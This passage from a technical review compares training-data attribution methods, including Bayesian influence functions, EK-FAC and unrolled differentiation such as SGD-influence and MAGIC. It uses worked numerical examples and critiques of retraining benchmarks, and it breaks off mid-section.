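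Kreer and colleagues computed normalised per-token scores for Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model. The strongest correlations linked tokens with related meanings: "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Sampling noise alone would not produce this pattern, but the pattern is weaker evidence about training because the covariance is symmetric. The score of "elle" on "She" equals the score of "She" on "elle", whichever of the two the model trained on. Text outside the training data also has a score, which is the rate at which the measurement would change if someone began to add that text.

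### What the settings do

The step size $\epsilon$ affects only the estimate, since the localised posterior does not depend on it. If it is too large, the samples spread too widely. In the three-point example with $\gamma=3$ and exact gradients, a step size of 0.1 makes the variance of the samples 18% too large, and the score is −0.61 instead of −0.51. A step size of 0.01 reduces the excess variance to 1.5%, but successive draws are nearly identical, so a chain needs many more steps to cover the distribution.

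The chain explores flat directions most slowly, because only the localisation term pulls the parameters back. With the plain update above, the effect of the starting point in these directions takes roughly $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps to fade. This is 20 steps with the settings for the ImageNet classifier, which used 1,000 draws per chain. It is about 1,300 steps with the settings for an experiment that compared Pythia models of different sizes, which used 500 draws per chain. A chain that short would end with about half of the intended variance in the flattest directions, so its short length would act as extra localisation. These figures are only a guide, because Kreer and colleagues report better results from a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size of each parameter. They also warn that SGLD's standard convergence guarantees may not hold for singular models.

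The inverse temperature $\tau$ multiplies the training loss in the localised posterior. Repeating the derivation of the covariance identity with this factor gives $-\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_m)$ as the derivative. Its leading term is

$$-g_f^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{\tau}I\Big)^{-1}g_m,$$

so the effective damping is $\gamma/\tau$. The factor $\tau$ in front of the covariance is the same for every example and does not affect a ranking, but a prediction of the size of an effect needs it. Lowering $\tau$ also widens the distribution, which gives the higher-order terms more weight. With a flat prior, the score of $x=5$ in the three-point example is $-(1+1/(18\tau))$.

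In practice, Kreer and colleagues tune $n\tau$ as a single number, reasoning that the effective number of examples in ordinary training need not equal $n$. For the ImageNet classifier, they set it to 10, far below the number of training images, and set the localisation strength to 1,000. Dividing the localisation strength by $n\tau$ gives a damping of 100 relative to the Hessian of the average loss. Under the Gaussian approximation, the score then treats all directions with curvature well below 100 almost equally, which is close to ignoring curvature. For the per-token scores on Pythia-2.8B, the damping was 3.5.

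Such choices might even determine a score's sign. For a query image of a lemon, the local BIF classed training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC classed them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be correct at different resolutions. At a coarse resolution, oranges would help the model recognise fruit, while at a fine one they would make it harder to tell a lemon from other fruit. They propose varying the settings to test this. Until someone does, an approximation error in either method would explain the disagreement equally well.

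One can also sample only some of the weights and hold the rest fixed. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues sampled the weights of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and in some cases the feedforward weights too. This saves computation, but it also changes the score, because a fixed weight cannot respond to the example. In the $a+b$ example, holding $b$ fixed changes the score of $x=5$ for the measurement $a$ from $3/(6+\gamma)$ to $3/(3+\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, $a$ accounts for all of the movement instead of half.

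There is no principled method yet for choosing $\gamma$ and $\tau$. Kreer and colleagues propose using them partly as tools for studying influence at several scales. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but it leaves anyone predicting the effects of retraining with two free settings that can change the answer.

### Two other Bayesian approaches

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a distribution over model parameters, but doesn't use the covariance identity. It assumes the distribution has a known form, usually Gaussian, and works out how the distribution's parameters change when examples leave the training set. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor per example, so dividing by a factor removes that example. For a Gaussian, this means subtracting what the example added to the precision (the inverse of the variance) and to the product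 of precision and mean. In the three-point example with a flat prior, each example adds 1 to the precision and $x$ to the product, for totals of 3 and 6. Removing $x=5$ leaves 2 and 1, so the new mean is 0.5, exactly what retraining gives.

For networks the subtraction is only an estimate. Nickl and colleagues use an earlier result that recasts common training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, as successive updates to such a distribution. If $\eta_t$ stands for the distribution's parameters at step $t$, in the form in which removal is subtraction, their estimate of the change from removing a set of examples $M$ is

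$$\hat\eta_t^{\setminus M}-\eta_t=\rho\sum_{j\in M}\tilde g_j(\eta_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the learning rate, which they often set to 1. Each $\tilde g_j$ is a natural gradient, the gradient of an example's expected loss rescaled to account for the geometry of the distribution. In effect, the model takes one training step backwards on the removed examples.

The classical influence function is a special case of the general equation. To derive it, use a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian, and replace the average gradients and Hessians over that Gaussian with their values at its centre. The general equation doesn't require the model to have converged, so it also applies during training. In its Gaussian version, the sensitivity to an example is the product of the model's error and its uncertainty on that example, and this explains why an example is influential. Nickl and colleagues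 mainly use these estimates to predict how well a model will do on unseen data, rather than to explain single outputs.

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead score a set of training examples by how much the model's uncertainty at the query, measured by entropy, would rise if the set were missing. To make this feasible for a network, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, a simpler probabilistic model, built from the gradients of the network's outputs. They show that the scores align with classical influence for single examples, and that for sets they favour diversity over near-duplicates.

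The criterion scores an example by how much it reduces uncertainty, regardless of which way it moves the prediction. In the three-point example with a flat prior, removing any one point raises the variance of $w$ from $1/3$ to $1/2$, which adds 0.20 to its entropy. The points 0, 1 and 5 therefore get the same score, even though deleting 0 or 1 lowers the query loss and deleting 5 raises it.

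## How well do Bayesian influence functions predict retraining, and at what cost?

Kreer and colleagues found that the local BIF predicts the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC on a small image classifier, but on a small language model its best score is half of EK-FAC's. Both results depend on details of the test.

### Retraining an image classifier

Kreer and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters. They set aside 2,500 training images for a short warm-up phase and drew an *attribution set*, the images that each method had to score, from the remaining 47,500. They varied the size of this set and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They retrained the network from scratch 100 times, each time on a random subset of the attribution set, and used the LDS to measure how well each method's scores predicted the query losses. They ran the whole procedure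 five times with different random seeds.

The BIF scores came from 4 sampling chains of 100 draws each. Their LDS was close to EK-FAC's: higher when the attribution set was small and slightly lower, within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods beat gradient similarity and TRAK, though TRAK normally averages over several trained models and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

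The scores varied widely between seeds, but within a seed the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity agreed with each other. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture what individual examples do.

There is independent evidence that noise in the LDS is at least part of the problem. Retraining on the same subset with a new seed gives a different loss, which lowers the correlation for every method. Suppose that random seeds cause $\lambda$ times as much variance in the query loss as the choice of subset does, and that each subset gets $R$ training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the noise multiplies the Pearson correlation by

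$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43. With one run per subset, as Kreer and colleagues used, even a perfect method would then score only about 0.48. The exact ceiling in Kreer and colleagues' experiment is unknown because they trained the network differently. All 10,000 queries also share the same 100 training runs, so averaging over queries doesn't remove the noise, and a bad set of runs lowers every method's score. This fits the pattern across seeds, though it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

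### Fine-tuning a language model

For the language model test, Kreer and colleagues started from a partly trained checkpoint of Pythia-14M, the smallest language model they studied. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time for one epoch on a random half of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The queries were 256 other Wikipedia sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
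| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's figure of 0.110 is the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. The search used the same test that the table reports, so the figure may overstate how well the BIF predicts retraining. EK-FAC worked well with its default settings.

Each fine-tuning run took only eight optimiser steps, because it used half of 4,096 sequences in batches of 256. Curvature has little time to affect the outcome in so few steps. This may be why gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, comes so close to EK-FAC.

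These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments". The BIF matches EK-FAC in the image experiment and does worse than the simplest baseline in the language experiment. An earlier workshop version by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, claimed only that performance was comparable to EK-FAC. EK-FAC was also not the strongest available competitor. ASTRA with averaging had already scored far higher than EK-FAC for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, but Kreer and colleagues describe ASTRA without testing it.

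They attribute the poor language result to the sampler. They think that nobody yet understands how the inverse temperature, localisation strength and step size interact in language models, and that better samplers and settings will close the gap.

The mathematics partly supports this reply. As the localisation strength $\gamma$ grows, the damped inverse Hessian approaches $I/\gamma$, and the exact local BIF ranks examples in the same order as gradient similarity on the sampled weights. With perfect sampling and a large enough $\gamma$, the BIF should therefore do about as well as gradient similarity. If it does much worse, that suggests sampling error or a problem with sampling only the attention weights.

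A rough calculation shows that sampling error could be large. With this test's settings ($\gamma=50{,}000$ and $\epsilon=2\times10^{-6}$), each plain SGLD step removes only 5% of the distance from the checkpoint in a flat direction, so successive draws are very similar. The 1,200 draws are therefore worth about 60 independent ones, which gives an estimated correlation a standard error of about 0.13. An error of that size could easily hide the weak correlations between most pairs of texts.

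But if the sampler is the problem, a better one might only make the BIF predict retraining as well as gradient similarity does. To outperform EK-FAC, the BIF would have to capture useful information about the shape of the loss that a damped Hessian misses, and the language experiment gives no evidence that it does.

### What the retraining test measures

The CIFAR-10 scores came from a network trained for eight epochs, while the retrained networks were trained for only one. The test therefore compares scores from a well-trained network with the effects of training examples early in training.

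The mismatch is worst with small attribution sets. In one setting, the attribution set is a tenth of the training data and each subset is a tenth of that, or 475 images. A batch holds 1,024, so an epoch on such a subset is at most one optimiser step. The BIF does best relative to EK-FAC when attribution sets are small. Kreer and colleagues note that the BIF's sensitivity to higher-order effects could explain this, but they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or a more mundane difference. Whatever the cause, a lead in such short runs is weak evidence about full retraining.

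The LDS formula printed in the paper by Kreer and colleagues also differs from the usual one. The usual formula, which Vary and colleagues set out, correlates across subsets for each query, then averages over queries. It measures how well a method predicts which training sets are good for a given query. The printed formula instead correlates across queries for each subset, then averages over subsets, so it measures how well a method predicts which queries will have a high loss after training on a given set.

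The two versions can disagree completely, as in the three-point example with queries at 0, 3 and 7, each with the loss $(w-q)^2/2$. Each cell below gives the classical prediction (the sum of the scores in the subset), then the loss after retraining.

| Subset | Query at 0 | Query at 3 | Query at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | −2; 0.125 | 1; 3.125 | 5; 21.125 |
| {0, 5} | 0.667; 3.125 | −0.333; 0.125 | −1.667; 10.125 |
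| {1, 5} | 1.333; 4.5 | −0.667; 0 | −3.333; 8 |

Down each column, predictions and losses are in the same order, so the usual LDS is 1. Across the rows, the rank correlations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the printed formula gives 0. This low score comes mostly from the query at 7, whose loss is high whichever points the model trains on. Influence scores predict changes in a loss, not its level. Conversely, a method that ignored the training data and gave every example the same score for a query, equal to the query's original loss, would still get 0.83 under the printed formula.

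The code may not follow the printed formula. Chance alone makes a correlation across 100 subsets vary by about 0.1 from query to query, and the standard deviations in the language experiment are just above that, which is weak evidence that the code computed the usual LDS. Until someone checks the code, these figures can't safely be compared with LDS values from other papers. Vary and colleagues, for example, report 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, but they also used a different Wikipedia dataset and averaged the scores over ten models and the losses over five runs per subset. Comparisons between methods within the Kreer experiments are safer because they all use the same formula, though the usual formula might rank the methods differently.

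### Sampler quality

On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues varied the localisation strength from 1,000 to 100,000 and $n\tau$, the effective number of examples, from 100 to 3,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the BIF's LDS was stable wherever the loss traces converged, though they diverged for some combinations of settings. On Pythia-14M, the LDS depended heavily on the settings.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges for networks like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, typically linear growth. Degenerate losses can violate this assumption. In the earlier example where all $n$ training losses are $w^4$, an SGLD step without noise multiplies $w$ by $1-2\epsilon nw^2$. Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\epsilon n)$, the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started,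 and the next step overshoots by even more.

A sampler may still be accurate near a checkpoint, because a short chain rarely moves that far. To test this, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted loss falls, and is lower for more degenerate minima. For a loss of $w^2$, the values of $w$ with a loss below $t$ span a length of $2t^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. For $w^4$, the length is $2t^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is 1/4.

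The exact coefficient can't be computed for most neural networks, but theorists have derived it for *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers against these exact values on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD came close to the exact values only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima.

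They also tried the samplers on a four-layer language model. The true coefficient is unknown for this model, so they could compare only the samplers' stability. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates over the course of training, and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD visibly failed by returning invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning.

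This is a good reason to prefer RMSProp-SGLD for influence scores, but the benchmark is easier than attribution. A sampler only has to get the average training loss right to estimate the coefficient. The BIF requires a separate covariance for every pair of training example and query, so a sampler could pass this benchmark and still rank training examples badly.

More careful sampling also takes more compute. *Patterning* (2026), which uses SGLD for related measurements, reports that larger steps made the sampler unstable in a model trained to check whether parentheses balance. The paper therefore used a very small step size and 5,000 draws per chain, 50 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

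### Scores for single tokens and images

Per-token scores can pick out related meanings, as with "She" and "elle", but scores for whole passages are less clear. Kreer and colleagues took a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, and used the BIF to rank 400 training sequences by their influence on the reply in Pythia-2.8B. Much of the top-ranked sequences' scores came from overlapping words and punctuation. Full stops matched full stops, "service" matched "services" and "serving", and "myself" matched "my". Grosse and colleagues had used EK-FAC and found the same reliance on shared words in small models.

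Neither method's top sequences were easy to interpret, though the 400 candidates may have included nothing relevant. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with identical settings sometimes changed its results, probably because its Hessian approximation depends on outputs sampled from the model. The BIF's results were more consistent, even across different sampler settings, but Kreer and colleagues did not check the per-token scores against retraining, so this consistency does not show that the scores are accurate.

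On Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, EK-FAC and the BIF chose the same training image as the most helpful in three of four published examples. They disagreed about whether images of oranges help with a query image of a lemon, and a similar reversal occurred for a seabird. EK-FAC's most harmful images had scores about as large in magnitude as its most helpful ones. The BIF's most harmful images had scores only about a tenth as large as its most helpful ones, and were harder to interpret.

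If the BIF was working at a coarser resolution, as they suggest, that would also explain why its harmful scores were so small, since few images make broad categories harder to recognise. To test directly which method is right about the oranges, one could retrain several networks without them, using different seeds, and see whether the loss on the lemon rises or falls.

### Computing cost

Kreer and colleagues compared speed on larger models by scoring 400 training sequences against 18 prompt-reply pairs, using Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on a machine with four GPUs. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same peak GPU memory. The experiment did not measure accuracy, because retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute.

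The BIF needs no preparation, but it has to compute every loss again at every draw. With 2,000 draws and 418 sequences, that makes

$$2{,}000\times418=836{,}000$$

forward passes. The SGLD steps themselves add gradients for 2,000 batches of 32 sequences. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation of the Hessian before it can score anything. This involves collecting statistics from a large sample of the training data, for which Kreer and colleagues prepared a million texts, and then decomposing matrices for each layer, at a cost that grows with the cube of the layer's width. The fitted matrices for Pythia-2.8B took up 41 GiB of disk space. Some of the hundredfold difference may reflect the hardware, because EK-FAC ran out of GPU memory in its normal mode and had to move part of its work to the CPU.

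With enough training data, EK-FAC becomes faster than the BIF. For a million training sequences and the same 18 queries, the BIF would need $2{,}000\times1{,}000{,}018$ forward passes, or about 2 billion. EK-FAC would need the same fit as before, plus roughly one gradient per training sequence. If the fit took nearly all of EK-FAC's time in the experiment, the two methods would take equally long at tens of thousands of training sequences.

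EK-FAC is also better suited to further queries, because it can reuse the fit. The BIF needs the loss on each new query at the same parameter settings as the training losses, which means replaying the old chains or running new ones. The BIF is better suited to token-level questions, because its token scores need no extra forward passes, while EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each query token.

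The BIF therefore takes the least compute for a large model with a few thousand candidate examples and a handful of queries, especially when scoring individual tokens. EK-FAC takes less compute for small models, for searches through a large dataset, and when new queries keep arriving. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Kreer and colleagues give the BIF's current limits as about 50 million tokens of data and 3 billion parameters. TrackStar, a refinement of TRAK, has been used on 160 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, although storing the compressed gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

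The later paper *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples from the same kind of localised posterior for Gemma 2 9B, which is about three times the size of the largest Pythia model in the speed comparison. It uses the samples to estimate susceptibilities, a related measure of how a model responds to changes in its data, rather than to score individual training examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the local BIF itself, but to detect anomalies.

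Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used the BIF to check an EK-FAC result about teaching language models to decline unanswerable questions. They rewrote selected training examples so that the responses declined to answer. The BIF scored the rewritten examples as more favourable to declining than the originals at every stage of fine-tuning, in agreement with EK-FAC. Retraining on the rewritten examples made the models decline more often. But Luo and colleagues had chosen the examples with EK-FAC, so their experiments don't test whether the BIF can be used to choose good examples.

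## How does unrolling a training run attribute behaviour to data?

*Unrolling* starts from the training run, a long chain of updates that each turn one set of parameters into the next. The final parameters are therefore a function of the weights given to the training examples, and the chain rule gives the derivative of that function. Classical and Bayesian influence functions start from the finished model instead, and have no term for the order of the data or the number of training steps.

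### The derivative of a training run

Suppose that the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and that step $t$ uses the mini-batch $B_t$ and the learning rate $\eta_t$. Putting the example weights inside each update gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in B_t}\beta_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

If the optimiser averages over the batch, $\eta_t$ includes the division by the batch size. The starting parameters, the batches and their order stay the same whatever the weights are. Setting every weight to one gives the original run, and changing only $\beta_m$ to zero gives the same run without example $m$'s gradient.

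Now differentiate both sides with respect to $\beta_m$. The weight affects the new parameters directly if $m$ is in the batch, and indirectly because it has already changed the old parameters:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\beta_m}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\beta_m}-\eta_t\,\mathbb{1}[m\in B_t]\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's weighted loss at $\theta_t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[m\in B_t]$ is one if the batch contains $m$ and zero otherwise. The derivative is zero at the start, because the weights have no effect on the initial parameters. Applying the equation step after step gives a sum over the steps that used the example:

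$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\beta_m}=-\sum_{t:\,m\in B_t}\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta_t).$$

The influence score is the dot product of this vector with the query gradient $\nabla f(\theta_T)$.

Each term starts with the push that the example gave to the parameters at step $t$, which is minus the learning rate times the example's gradient. The factors in front describe how the later training steps change that push. Along a direction with curvature $h$, one step multiplies a small displacement by $1-\eta h$. In a moderately curved direction this factor is between zero and one, so later steps gradually undo the push. In a flat direction it is exactly one, so the push remains unchanged. Where the curvature is negative it is greater than one, so the push grows. Each $H_t$ comes from the batch at that step, so later examples determine how much of an earlier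 example's effect remains.

The order of the data now matters. In one pass over the three points with a step size of one half, each step halves any earlier displacement of $w$. If $x=5$ comes last, the derivative of the final $w$ with respect to that point's weight is 2.25. If it comes first, the derivative is 2.5 after that step, and the next two steps reduce it to 0.625.

The formula has no inverse Hessian, so it doesn't require the loss to have a unique minimum or training to have converged, and it has no damping or localisation strength to choose.

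The classical formula reappears as a limit. Suppose that full-batch gradient descent stays at a minimum where the curvature is positive in every direction, and that the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable. The gradient and Hessian are then the same at every step, and the factors form a geometric series:

$$\eta\big(I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\cdots\big)=H^{-1}.$$

The inverse Hessian thus gives the combined effect of a constant push over infinitely many steps. If a run stops early, the effect is the sum of only the first few terms of the series.

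### An early stop in the three-point example

Suppose full-batch gradient descent starts from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The summed Hessian is 3, so every factor is $1-0.1\times3=0.7$. Three steps take $w$ to 0.6, 1.02 and 1.314, well short of the minimum at 2. The example $x=5$ contributes to the derivative of the final $w$ as follows.

| Step | $w$ before the step | Push from $x=5$ | Later factors | Contribution |
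|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.7 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.398 | none | 0.398 |

The contributions add up to 0.951. The query gradient at 1.314 is −1.686, so the unrolled score is about −1.60. The classical formula gives −2.07 at the same point. This is too large in magnitude because the formula multiplies the example's gradient by $1/3$, the sum of the whole series, whereas the first three terms add up to 0.219.

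If the weight of $x=5$ falls by 10% and the three steps run again, the query loss rises by 0.167. Unrolling predicts a rise of 0.160, and the classical formula predicts 0.207.

Deleting an example is a much larger change. The next table compares the predictions for each point with the result of repeating the three steps without that point.

| Deleted example | Unrolled prediction | Classical prediction | True change in query loss |
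|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | −0.243 | −0.738 | −0.242 |
| $x=1$ | +0.126 | −0.176 | +0.163 |
| $x=5$ | +1.60 | +2.07 | +2.38 |

For $x=5$, the classical figure is closer only by accident. The loss rises at an increasing rate as the weight falls, so a straight-line prediction from the correct slope is too small. The classical slope is too steep, which offsets part of the shortfall. The change is too large for either derivative to predict its effect accurately.

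The classical formula gets the sign wrong for $x=1$ because it uses only the final gradient, at $w=1.314$, where this example pulls $w$ down, away from 3. During the first two steps, $w$ was below 1 and the example pulled it up. Those upward pulls outweigh the slight downward pull in the third step, so the example helped this run. Unrolling gets the sign right because it uses the gradient from each step.

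### Working backwards through the run

The step table follows one training example forwards. Doing this for a real model would require a separate vector for each training example, with one entry per parameter. *Reverse-mode differentiation*, the method behind ordinary backpropagation, multiplies in the opposite order, starting with the query gradient and carrying a single vector back through the run.

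In the example, the backward sweep starts with −1.686. Multiplying this by the push of 0.398 from step 3 gives −0.671. The sweep then multiplies −1.686 by 0.7 to get −1.180, and multiplying that by the push of 0.440 from step 2 gives −0.519. Repeating this one step further back gives −0.413. The three products add up to −1.60, as before. The same sweep can also score $x=0$ and $x=1$, so one sweep scores every training example for one query. It doesn't need the full Hessian, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, using a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient.

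The difficulty is memory, because the sweep needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) pointed out in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* that storing this history would take tens of terabytes for a model with a gigabyte of parameters trained for tens of thousands of steps.

Maclaurin and colleagues wanted to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as learning rates. Others had already differentiated through training on small problems. To avoid storing the training history, Maclaurin and colleagues ran training backwards. SGD with momentum keeps a velocity alongside the parameters. At the end of a step, one can subtract the velocity from the parameters to recover the old parameters, compute the gradient there, and then use it to recover the old velocity.

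Reversing a training run fails on a real computer because each step multiplies the velocity by a number below one, and rounding discards the last digits of the result. Running backwards magnifies this error at every step. Maclaurin and colleagues stored exactly the information that rounding would have discarded. With a momentum of 0.9, this took about 200 times less memory than storing the whole history.

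They also noted that the training data and any weights on it are hyperparameters too. To demonstrate this, they started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and adjusted the pixels until a network trained on them did better at recognising real handwriting. The same calculation could also give the derivative with respect to an example's weight, but they did not use it to explain a model's behaviour.

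### SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara turned the idea into an attribution method in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). They defined an example's *SGD-influence* as the difference between the actual run and a counterfactual run with the same starting point and batches but without that example's gradient. They estimated it with the sum of products derived above, reversing the sign because their scores measure the effect of removing the example.

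The method stores the parameters, learning rate and batch membership at every training step, then works backwards through the record. To test it, Hara and colleagues trained on only 200 examples at a time, so that they could rerun training without each example in turn. They compared the estimated and true effects on validation loss using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The classical influence-function estimates for the neural networks used a damping of 1.

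| Data | Logistic regression: unrolled | Logistic regression: classical | Small network: unrolled | Small network: classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups (text) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Unrolling does better in every column, as expected when the target is a rerun of the same SGD steps. Its estimates are less accurate for networks than for logistic regression. A poor inverse Hessian cannot explain a correlation of 0.45, because the unrolled estimate is the exact derivative for these runs, apart from rounding error. The error must come from extrapolating linearly from that derivative to full deletion of an example, even though each example was only 1/200 of the data and each network had only two hidden layers of eight units.

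For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the error that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when longer runs use smaller learning rates. This is a worst-case bound, but it guarantees very little about accuracy in long runs.

On full-sized MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hara and colleagues used the scores to find harmful training images, and removing those images significantly lowered the test error. In the main experiment they left the images out only in the last of 20 epochs, so the improvement shows that the scores captured influence late in training. For several years, exact unrolling was used only on small models. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no case that used a larger model than Hara and colleagues had, with roughly 300,000 parameters.

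### Metagradients and Adam

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made exact unrolling practical for much larger models. A *metagradient* is the derivative of a measurement of the trained model with respect to a choice made before training. When that choice is how much weight to give each training example, the metagradient is the vector of unrolled influence scores.

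Most language models train with Adam, which needs more than the parameters to take its next step. It also keeps a running average $a_t$ of the gradient and a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large. With $g_t$ for the weighted batch gradient, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

$$a_{t+1}=\rho_1a_t+(1-\rho_1)g_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=\rho_2v_t+(1-\rho_2)g_t^2,$$

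$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{a_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\epsilon_{\text{root}}}+\epsilon}.$$

An example's gradient therefore stays in both averages after its batch has passed, and affects the direction and length of later steps. To capture this, we treat $s_t=(\theta_t,a_t,v_t)$ as a single *optimiser state* and replace each factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ with the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one. The vector in the backward sweep becomes three times as long, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

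The constant $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ keeps the derivative bounded. Without it, the derivative of $1/\sqrt v$ is $-\tfrac12v^{-3/2}$, whose magnitude grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero, so a parameter that has received almost no gradient could dominate every score.

### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues solved the memory problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. It requires deterministic training, with the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice fixed, so that any state can be recomputed by restarting from an earlier one. Maclaurin and colleagues had considered storing occasional states and recomputing the rest, but expected this to take too much memory for large networks. REPLAY uses less memory by storing states in a hierarchy.

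For a run with eight states, $s_0$ to $s_7$, REPLAY splits each stretch of training in two. It first trains to the end, keeping only $s_0$ and $s_4$. It then restarts from $s_4$, saves $s_6$, and continues to $s_7$. The backward sweep uses $s_7$ and $s_6$, deletes them, and restarts from $s_4$ to get $s_5$. REPLAY then handles the first half the same way, starting from $s_0$. It repeats eight training steps in all and never holds more than four states at once.

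Splitting each stretch into more than two parts takes more memory but repeats fewer training steps. With $k$ parts, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and repeats on the order of $T\log_kT$ steps. For a run with 1,024 states, $k=2$ requires at most 11 stored states and about four and a half extra training runs, while $k=32$ requires at most 63 stored states and only about one extra run.

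### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied REPLAY to example weights. The method has five steps:

1. Train the model deterministically with every example weight at one, saving the few states that REPLAY needs.
2. Differentiate the query measurement with respect to the final optimiser state. Call the result $\Delta_T$. For Adam, its entries for the two running averages are zero, because the measurement depends only on the parameters.
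3. Recover the previous state $s_t$ and its batch. For each example in the batch, take the dot product of $\Delta_{t+1}$ with the derivative of the new state with respect to that example's weight, and add it to the example's score.
4. Multiply $\Delta_{t+1}$ by the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one, to get $\Delta_t$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sweep reaches the start of training.

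The result is the derivative of the measurement with respect to every training example's weight for that one run, exact up to rounding error. In tests on image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, these derivatives almost perfectly predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data when retraining used the same random choices as the original run.

Ilyas and Engstrom state that the method needs $T+T\log T$ training steps and $\log T$ stored states. In practice, attributing one query took 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one GPU. Attribution takes longer than training because it replays steps and differentiates through a gradient calculation. This differentiation takes two to three times as many operations as the gradient itself and cannot yet use some of the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

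Each further query needs another backward sweep, so MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one CIFAR-10 query, but their running time barely increases as queries are added. They should therefore become faster than MAGIC somewhere between tens of queries and a hundred. A developer who wants to explain an average, such as the loss over a whole test set, can treat it as a single query, which needs only one sweep.

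The sizes reported for metagradients can overstate how much of the model or the training run they cover. Engstrom and colleagues used them with Gemma-2B, a language model of 2 billion parameters, but fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. To select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they trained for 3,125 steps but introduced the example weights only at step 2,800, so the backward sweep has to cover only the last 325 steps. That is enough to improve a dataset, but it does not measure an example's influence over the whole run.

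### When the derivative predicts nothing

An exact derivative is useful only if it describes more than an infinitesimal change. Suppose that the query loss after training depended on one example's weight as

$$f(\beta)=\beta+0.01\sin(1000\beta).$$

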